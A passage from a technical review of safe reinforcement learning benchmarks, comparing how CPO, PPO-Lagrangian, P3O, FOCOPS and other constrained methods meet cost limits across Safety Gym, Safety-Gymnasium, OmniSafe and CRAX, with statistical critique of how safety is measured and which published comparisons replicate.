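Ray and colleagues argue that a measure of safety during training should cover everything the agent did, not only separate tests. Measuring safety this way can change the ranking more than any choice of window. P3O has the most wins in CRAX, but Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on cumulative violation, and P3O had the highest total on five of the six level 1 tasks where any of the four exceeded the limit.

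### Means, runs and episodes

Most runs can exceed the cost limit even when the mean cost is under it. Spoor and colleagues point out that a method that performs well on average can still produce runs that violate the constraint, and they ask whether practitioners should therefore train with stricter limits.

The next table uses four of their results with a limit of 25. The last three columns show the probability that a single run exceeds each cost, assuming that costs are normally distributed across runs and that the reported means and standard deviations are the true values.

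| Task and update rule | Mean cost | Label | Above 25 | Above 27.5 | Above 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1, gradient | 25.5 ± 0.6 | Unsafe | 82% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| PointButton1, gradient | 26.7 ± 2.3 | Unsafe | 77% | 37% | Under 0.1% |
| PointButton1, PID | 24.9 ± 8.4 | Safe | 49% | 38% | 11% |
| HopperVelocity, gradient | 24.5 ± 6.2 | Safe | 47% | 32% | 5% |

The labels would mislead someone who plans to train one agent and deploy it. On PointButton1, about one in nine runs with the "safe" PID rule would have a cost above 35, while runs with the "unsafe" gradient update almost never would.

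Costs also vary between episodes of the same policy. Sootla and colleagues designed a double-pendulum task in which performance conflicts with safety. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO learned to favour performance from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the cost limit on average, but some episodes resembled those of an agent trained without a constraint.

The measures can disagree even within one evaluation. On the hardest level of MetaDrive, Tetteh and Fleming compared their method with PPO-Lagrangian on ten matched seeds. Their method lowered the share of episodes with more than four times the allowed cost on nine seeds, the share of episodes over the limit on eight, and the mean cost on seven. On the medium level, it lowered the mean cost on four of five seeds but each of the other two measures on three. Researchers who chose their measure after seeing the results could make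 the method look somewhat better or worse.

### The outlier filter in OmniSafe's case study

OmniSafe's *Case Study* judges oscillation partly by the largest constraint violations during training, which it calls extremes. But its plots omit points beyond three standard deviations, which are the points most likely to be extremes.

How much this hides depends on the data used to calculate the standard deviation, which the *Case Study* doesn't specify. Suppose the filter pools all 50,000 episodes from one method's five runs on one task. If 98% of them have a mean cost of 25 with a standard deviation of 15, and the other 2% occur during spikes and have a cost of 200, the cutoff is about 114. The filter then removes all 1,000 spike episodes, and the method looks stable.

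If spikes make up 20% of episodes instead, they raise the standard deviation enough to move the cutoff to about 274, and every spike stays in the plot. A pooled filter can therefore remove rare large spikes but keep frequent ones of the same size.

A filter applied separately to each short stretch of training would do less harm. When cost swings upwards, the local mean rises with it, so the filter would mainly remove episodes that are unusual for that point in training, such as those with an unlucky obstacle layout.

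The filter can't have created the large extremes that the *Case Study* reports for PPO-Lagrangian, since removing points can't make extremes larger. The finding that PID control markedly reduces them is less certain. PID control may have made spikes smaller, or it may have made them rare enough for the filter to remove. Either would be an improvement, but the difference matters to anyone concerned about the worst case. Plotting every episode, or listing the highest cost in each run, would show which happened.

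### Testing at several cost limits

The best method can also change with the limit. Spoor and colleagues found that on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10, the gradient update had the highest return among the safe methods. With a limit of 25, no method was safe, but the fixed multiplier and the gradient update exceeded the limit by only about 2%. Some apparent effects of the limit may therefore also be due to chance.

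Varying the cost limit is still worthwhile because small differences in cost control have a large effect on return where return rises steeply with the allowed cost, and little effect where the curve is flat. Spoor and colleagues recommend testing each task at two or three limits that cover both steep and flat regions, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1, 50 and 150 for PointButton1, and 5 and 400 for AntVelocity. The usual limit of 25 isn't on their list for any of the eight tasks.

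Results at several cost limits also let researchers compare methods at equal cost. If a method has returns of 20 at a cost of 22 and 24 at a cost of 30, linear interpolation gives a return of about 21.5 at a cost of 25. Researchers can compare this with another method's return at the same cost without labeling either method unsafe.

### Scores that keep the information

The simplest improvement is to plot return against cost, with one dot per run and a confidence interval for each mean. For PointButton1 with a cost limit of 25, the intervals would be as follows.

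| Update rule | Return, 95% interval | Cost, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4.9 to 6.3 | 25.1 to 28.4 |
| PID | 4.3 to 6.5 | 18.8 to 30.9 |

The returns are indistinguishable. The gradient update probably exceeds the limit slightly, and the PID rule could be well below or well above it, so these results don't support ranking PID first.

The second number to report is the probability that a new run exceeds a given cost c. If results are normally distributed, n runs with mean x̄ and standard deviation s give an estimate of

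$$P(C_{\text{new}}>c)=1-F_{n-1}\!\left(\frac{c-\bar x}{s\sqrt{1+1/n}}\right),$$

where F is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. It allows for uncertainty in both the mean and the standard deviation. For a cost of 35 on PointButton1, it gives about 14% for the PID rule and 0.4% for the gradient update. When a few runs fail completely, the normal assumption is poor, and it's better to count violations directly. But counts need many runs. If five runs in ten exceed the limit, the 95% interval for the true share is about 19% to 81%.

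*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* reports interquartile means with 95% intervals over ten seeds, the share of 10,000 episodes that were safe, the lowest such share for any seed, and the largest violation. The last two would reveal a single bad seed that the interquartile mean discards.

If a benchmark has to label methods as meeting or failing a cost limit, it should allow a tolerance around the limit. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 10%, a method meets the limit if the whole confidence interval for its mean cost is at or below 27.5, fails if the whole interval is above 27.5, and is otherwise undecided. On PointGoal1, the gradient update meets the limit, with an interval of 25.1 to 25.9, and the PID rule fails, with an interval of 29.4 to 32.3. Both methods are undecided on PointButton1.

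A tolerance also makes extra seeds useful again. If the PID rule's true cost on PointButton1 is 24.85 ± 8.39, the probability that its measured mean exceeds 27.5 is 29% with three seeds, 16% with ten and 4% with thirty. A method can still have a true mean of 27.5, but Lagrangian training with a limit of 25 doesn't push the cost towards that value. The training limit has to stay at 25, because with a training limit of 27.5 the measured mean would again be about equally likely to land on either side of the threshold.

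Tomilin and colleagues' detailed results list only mean costs, so we can't apply the interval version to CRAX. In the next table, we instead raise the cutoff for the mean from 25 to 27.5 across all 24 combinations of task and level.

| Method | Safe, cutoff 25 | Safe, cutoff 27.5 | Wins, cutoff 25 | Wins, cutoff 27.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 24 | 2 | 1 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 23 | 6 | 6 |
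| PID-Lagrangian | 19 | 24 | 1 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 22 | 8 | 7 |
| CRPO | 14 | 21 | 3 | 5 |
| PPOCost | 12 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Sauté | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The two Lagrangian methods no longer differ in their number of safe tasks. Five methods now meet the limit in at least 21 of 24 cases, while the other three stay at 12 or fewer. CRPO gains seven safe cases and two wins, although its policies have not changed.

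The right tolerance depends on the application. Ten percent is reasonable for comparing algorithms in simulation, where the cost limit of 25 is itself a convention. If every unit of cost above the limit means real damage, the margin should be below the limit, and a method should pass only if nearly all of its runs stay under 25. With a standard deviation of 8.39, the mean cost would have to be about 11 to keep 95% of runs under 25.

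## Which published comparisons replicate

Most later work builds on the comparison in the report that introduced Safety Gym. Ray and colleagues trained unconstrained PPO, unconstrained TRPO, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on its 18 constrained tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds per algorithm on each task. Training lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. The Lagrangian methods kept cost near or below the limit, while CPO exceeded it on nearly every task, contradicting the original 2017 CPO results.

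Ray and colleagues published the report on OpenAI's website, and some later papers cite it with the wrong preprint number. Spoor and colleagues, for example, give the number for *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019), which compares methods that learn Atari games from a fixed dataset, with no cost limit.

### The 2019 results

To average over tasks, Ray and colleagues compared each result with that of unconstrained PPO on the same task. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the normalised return and violation are

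$$\bar J_R=\frac{J_R}{J_R^{\text{PPO}}},\qquad \bar M_C=\frac{\max(0,\;J_C-d)}{J_C^{\text{PPO}}-d}.$$

If PPO has a cost of 65 and another method has a cost of 35, that method's violation is 10/40 = 0.25. Each cell in the table shows return, then violation.

| Method | All 18 tasks | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.240, 0.026 | 0.348, 0.054 | 0.373, 0.004 | 0.000, 0.021 |
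| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331, 0.018 | 0.565, 0.014 | 0.374, 0.022 | 0.054, 0.019 |
| CPO | 0.784, 0.593 | 1.005, 0.353 | 0.794, 0.361 | 0.552, 1.065 |
| Unconstrained TRPO | 1.094, 1.132 | 1.436, 0.975 | 1.158, 0.909 | 0.688, 1.513 |

CPO earned more than twice as much return as either Lagrangian method. It ranks below them only because Ray and colleagues place every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. CPO still reduced violations to about half those of unconstrained TRPO, the algorithm it builds on.

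The small violations of the Lagrangian methods could be noise. Runs below the limit count as zero violation, so they can't offset runs above it. If unconstrained PPO exceeds the limit by 100, a method whose runs average exactly the limit of 25, with a standard deviation of 6.5, would still have a violation of 0.026.

On Doggo, the Lagrangian methods were safe but learned almost nothing. The comparison is more informative for Point and Car.

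### Why CPO might exceed the limit

At each update, CPO looks for the change in network parameters Δ that should improve return most, subject to two conditions:

$$\max_{\Delta}\; g^{\top}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad (J_C-d)+b^{\top}\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\Delta^{\top}H\Delta\le\delta.$$

Here g and b are the gradients of return and cost. The first condition requires the predicted cost, extrapolated linearly from the current policy, to be within the limit. The second limits how far the policy can move, with H measuring how strongly each change in parameters affects the policy's behaviour.

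Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to errors in these approximations, and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks where CPO had worked before. They didn't test this explanation separately. Ji and colleagues also warn that the extrapolation and inverting H, which is very large for a neural network, can produce bad updates.

Such errors could affect CPO more than a Lagrangian method because CPO doesn't accumulate past violations. If the cost limit is 25 and every update leaves cost 10 higher than predicted, then when cost is 35, CPO calculates a change that should bring it to 25, but cost stays at 35. With PPO-Lagrangian, λ keeps rising as long as cost is above 25, so a constant error can't keep cost above the limit permanently.

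Bias against CPO is unlikely to explain the difference between the two papers' CPO results, since Joshua Achiam is the first author of the CPO paper and a co-author of the Safety Gym report. But in the Safety Gym report, Ray and colleagues left out a learned failure predictor that the 2017 version of CPO used. They also tuned each class of algorithm by hand and caution that the results may not show any algorithm at its best.

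### Later reruns of CPO and the Lagrangian methods

There seems to be no study devoted to replicating the 2019 results. The evidence comes from researchers who reran the same methods for other purposes, mainly to test new code libraries.

Safety-Gymnasium includes all nine level 1 tasks from Safety Gym, so we can calculate the same two averages from Ji and colleagues' SafePO results. The violations in the last column may be slightly too low because we calculated them from the mean cost on each task instead of the cost of each run.

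| Method | Ray and colleagues: return, violation | Ji and colleagues: return, violation |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35, 0.03 | 0.30, 0.09 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.51, 0.02 | 0.52, 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.95, 0.76 | 0.62, 0.08 |

The results for TRPO-Lagrangian are almost identical, but CPO's violation is nearly 90% smaller. CPO's violation is now about the same as PPO-Lagrangian's and its return is twice as high, so CPO looks better than PPO-Lagrangian on these averages.

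CPO's average return depends heavily on one task, PointPush1, where CPO earned 2.22 times as much as unconstrained PPO. This can only happen if PPO was far from the best possible policy. Without PointPush1, the average return is 0.42 for CPO and 0.48 for TRPO-Lagrangian.

The smaller violations could be due to the adjusted robots, the new code or other settings. Ji and colleagues tested the effect of the code by running three libraries on the same tasks with the same limit. The libraries are SafePO, OpenAI's original Safety Starter Agents, and RL-Safety-Algorithms, another open-source collection. The next table averages the results over four navigation tasks: Goal and Button at level 1, for Point and Car. Each cell shows return relative to PPO, then cost.

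| Library | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Starter Agents | 0.70, 70 | 0.34, 18 | 0.40, 23 |
| SafePO | 0.44, 38 | 0.28, 23 | 0.44, 27 |
| RL-Safety-Algorithms | 0.18, 62 | – | 0.26, 20 |

The full 2019 pattern replicates with OpenAI's code, even though the robots have changed. CPO also exceeded the limit on all four tasks in all three libraries, so its failure to enforce the constraint isn't specific to one implementation. The size of the failure varies by implementation, with an average excess of 45 with OpenAI's code and 13 with SafePO.

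OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* also reports results on eight navigation tasks after 10 million steps. CPO exceeded the cost limit on all eight tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian on six and PPO-Lagrangian on five. Their average costs were 40, 29 and 33, and their average returns were 7.8, 8.0 and 4.6, respectively. These figures come from a benchmark page in what appears to be a copy of the library's documentation, so the official figures may differ.

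These results are not fully independent of those for SafePO. Ji and colleagues list unconstrained PPO's cost on Ant Velocity as 38.33 times the limit, or about 958, and OmniSafe lists 958.13. Their PPO costs match to within rounding on all six velocity tasks, so they almost certainly come from the same runs, although most of the other entries differ.

The advantage of Lagrangian methods in enforcing the limit disappears on the velocity tasks. In both sources, CPO met the limit on all six, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it by about 11% to 12% on Swimmer. PPO-Lagrangian had the higher return on most of these tasks, but CPO's return was clearly higher on Hopper in both sources. Ji and colleagues link oscillating performance to task randomness. The velocity tasks have no obstacles to rearrange, so CPO may predict cost more accurately there.

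Ji and colleagues also state that every safe algorithm met the limit on the velocity tasks, but in their own results some exceeded it. TRPO-Lagrangian, for example, had 2.4 times the allowed cost on Humanoid.

The 2019 pattern partly reappears when several agents share control of one body. On seven multi-agent velocity tasks, a multi-agent version of CPO exceeded the cost limit four times, by 3% to 30%. The multi-agent version of PPO-Lagrangian never exceeded it, but on six of them its cost was at most 2% of the limit, so it was probably giving up return unnecessarily.

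Neither of the two large studies with ten seeds, by Spoor and colleagues and by Tomilin and colleagues, includes CPO, so the comparison with CPO still relies on small samples.

### PPO or the multiplier?

CPO builds on TRPO, so it differs from PPO-Lagrangian in both its underlying policy optimizer and how it handles constraints. TRPO-Lagrangian is a fairer comparison, and it generally achieves higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian on navigation tasks. Its return was higher for all three robots in the 2019 results, on 12 of 20 navigation tasks in Ji and colleagues' results, and on six of eight in OmniSafe's. A method that outperforms PPO-Lagrangian may therefore not outperform the best simple Lagrangian baseline.

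Two published comparisons support the claim that Lagrangian methods oscillate more than CPO. Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian's cost was far above or far below the limit more often during training than CPO's, and OmniSafe's *Case Study* also reports larger fluctuations for PPO-Lagrangian. Both compare a PPO-based method with a TRPO-based one, so the difference could be partly due to PPO. Running TRPO-Lagrangian as well would show how much the multiplier contributes.

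### PPO-Lagrangian on PointGoal1

The table lists PPO-Lagrangian results on PointGoal1 with a limit of 25. CRAX calls its version Point Goal. A dash means the paper's main text doesn't give the number of steps.

| Source | Code | Return | Cost | Seeds | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray and colleagues | Safety Starter Agents | Plotted only | Plotted only | 3 | 10 million |
| Ji and colleagues | Safety Starter Agents | 66% of PPO | 19.3 | At least 3 | – |
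| Ji and colleagues | SafePO | 47% of PPO | 37.5 | At least 3 | – |
| OmniSafe | OmniSafe | 12.96 ± 6.95 | 25.80 ± 34.99 | 5 | 10 million |
| Spoor and colleagues | OmniSafe | 22.83 ± 1.85 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 10 | 35 million |
| Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX | 34.3 | 24.9 | 10 | 500 million |

These rows cover three versions of the task. The 2019 runs used the original Safety Gym robot, the next four rows used the adjusted robot in Safety-Gymnasium, and CRAX used a different simulator with deliberately harder navigation. So the CRAX return of 34.3 is not evidence that its code is better or that the other results are wrong.

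The two OmniSafe rows use the same task and library, but their returns differ by a factor of 1.8. Even if the whole ± 6.95 came from differences between the five seeds, the gap would be about three standard errors, so seed noise alone is unlikely to explain it. Spoor and colleagues trained for three and a half times as long, with gradient-ratio scaling, a starting λ of 1 and larger networks than SafePO's default. Because the conditions differed, the gap is not a failure to replicate. Spoor and colleagues' learning curves at 10 million steps would show how much of it is due to longer training.

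The spread in cost differs even more, from ± 0.56 to ± 34.99, and the way each group measured it probably explains most of this. OmniSafe describes ten evaluation rounds across several seeds, and its run script lists five. For n runs with non-negative costs and a mean of m, the standard deviation can't exceed

$$s_{\max}=m\sqrt n.$$

The same documentation lists a cost of 31.1 ± 80.0 for P3O on this task, but the standard deviation across five runs with that mean could be at most 69.5. The ± for P3O must therefore include variation between episodes, and the same is probably true for PPO-Lagrangian. Spoor and colleagues averaged each run over the last 5% of training, or about 1,750 episodes, which removes nearly all of that variation.

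Short evaluations may also explain some of the disagreement between SafePO and Safety Starter Agents. If episodic cost has a standard deviation of 35 and each mean comes from 30 episodes, the 95% interval for SafePO's cost runs from about 25 to 50. The difference of 18 between the two libraries' mean costs is then about two standard errors, before including variation between seeds. The code may cause some of that difference, but one evaluation of this size can't establish that.

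### PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity

Results on Ant Velocity agree much better. The returns marked "about" for Ji and colleagues are converted from their normalised scores using OmniSafe's PPO return of 5,978.

| Source | Code | Return | Cost | Seeds | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Safety Starter Agents | About 1,850 | 15.3 | At least 3 | – |
| Ji and colleagues | SafePO | About 3,230 | 5.5 | At least 3 | – |
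| Tomilin and colleagues | OmniSafe | About 3,000 | About 25 | 10 | 2 million |
| Tomilin and colleagues | CRAX | About 3,000 | About 25 | 10 | 2 million |
| OmniSafe | OmniSafe | 3,262 ± 80 | 12.1 ± 6.6 | 5 | 10 million |
| Spoor and colleagues | OmniSafe | 3,387 ± 23 | 27.8 ± 5.0 | 10 | 35 million |

Five of the six returns are within 13% of each other. Because the constraint limits speed directly, policies that respect it can't differ much in return once they have learned to run. The returns in the three rows with OmniSafe's code also rise steadily with the number of steps, as expected if they come from the same learning process at different points.

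OpenAI's original code is the exception. On Humanoid Velocity, PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO earned 5% to 7% of PPO's return with that code, compared with 71% to 72% with SafePO. The three methods handle the constraint differently, so the cause is more likely to be something they share, such as network settings or the treatment of observations, than the safety mechanism.

Scores relative to PPO are especially hard to compare across papers because the PPO baseline varies. OmniSafe lists a return of 5,978 for unconstrained PPO on Ant Velocity in one table and 4,296 in another. The second table also lists 2,607 for PPO from the Tianshou library and 1,781 for PPO from Stable-Baselines3. PPO-Lagrangian's return of 3,262 is 55% of the highest of these four PPO returns and 183% of the lowest.

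### Baselines in recent comparisons

A new method can look much better or slightly worse than PPO-Lagrangian depending on which PPO-Lagrangian results it is compared with. Suppose a method has a return of 20 and a cost of 25 on PointGoal1. Its return would be 54% higher than the PPO-Lagrangian return in OmniSafe's documentation, but 12% lower than the one Spoor and colleagues obtained with the same library.

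Percentage reductions in cost have the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report up to 67% lower average cost for ADRC-Lagrangian, which is hard to interpret without the baseline's cost on the same task. For example, a method that ended exactly at the limit on PointGoal1 would have 33% lower cost than PPO-Lagrangian had in SafePO, but only 2% lower than it had in the runs by Spoor and colleagues. No other group seems to have rerun ADRC-Lagrangian.

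Tetteh and Fleming compared their camera-based method with PPO-Lagrangian on MetaDrive and FormulaOne. The tables above contain neither environment, so they can't show whether the baseline performed as well as it should. Another group would need to train the baseline to check this.

The CRAX results are easier to check, and the Ant Velocity returns above suggest that its baseline is sound on at least that task. CRAX ranks P3O and FOCOPS above PPO-Lagrangian by number of wins, but earlier results only partly support that ranking.

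In OmniSafe's results, P3O had a lower return than PPO-Lagrangian on 13 of 14 tasks and exceeded the limit on 10, while PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on 6. On PointGoal1, P3O's return was 1.6, compared with 12.96 for PPO-Lagrangian. This is the clearest reversal among these comparisons, but the simulators, tasks and training lengths all differ, so we can't tell which of them caused it.

OmniSafe's *Case Study* also describes P3O as safer than PPO-Lagrangian during training, based on four tasks. In CRAX, however, Tomilin and colleagues measured more cumulative violations for P3O than for PPO-Lagrangian.

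FOCOPS has a somewhat better record. It had a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian on 10 of 14 tasks in OmniSafe's results, but on only 13 of 26 in Ji and colleagues' results. On Point Goal, its return was 9% to 19% higher in both sources and in CRAX, although tuning ordinary PPO settings nearly closed the gap in CRAX. Ji and colleagues also tested the original FOCOPS code. Its cost was within the limit on all six velocity tasks but 1.5 to 6 times the limit on the four navigation tasks.

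### Sorting the claims

The most reliable claim is that unconstrained PPO exceeds the cost limit. It exceeded the limit on all 26 tasks that Ji and colleagues tested, all 14 in OmniSafe's results, and 21 of 24 combinations of task and level in CRAX. PPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost than unconstrained PPO on every task in the first two sources.

PPO-Lagrangian also ended near the cost limit in Spoor and colleagues' long runs, and it never went far above it in CRAX. But it was within 10% of the limit on only two of 26 tasks in Ji and colleagues' results and one of 14 in OmniSafe's. Shorter training gives λ less time to settle, and a few dozen evaluation episodes give only a rough estimate of cost.

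The next table lists claims that hold under some conditions.

| Claim | Where it held | Where it failed or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| CPO exceeds the limit more than Lagrangian methods | Most navigation tasks, especially with OpenAI's code | Single-agent velocity tasks, and PointGoal1 in SafePO |
| TRPO-Lagrangian earns more than PPO-Lagrangian | Most navigation tasks in three sources | Little difference on most velocity tasks |
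| PID control reduces violations during training | The 2020 sweeps, CRAX, and the comparison by Ji and colleagues | Gains too small to have an effect |
| P3O beats PPO-Lagrangian | CRAX, by number of wins | OmniSafe's results |
| FOCOPS beats PPO-Lagrangian | CRAX and most of OmniSafe's tasks | Half of the tasks tested by Ji and colleagues, and CRAX after tuning |

Some claims seem never to have been tested independently, including the advantages of ADRC-Lagrangian and of Tetteh and Fleming's method, and the explanation that approximation errors cause CPO's violations. A direct test of that explanation would compare the predicted and actual change in cost after each CPO update. If the actual change consistently exceeded the prediction by about as much as CPO's final cost exceeds the limit, the explanation would be much more convincing.
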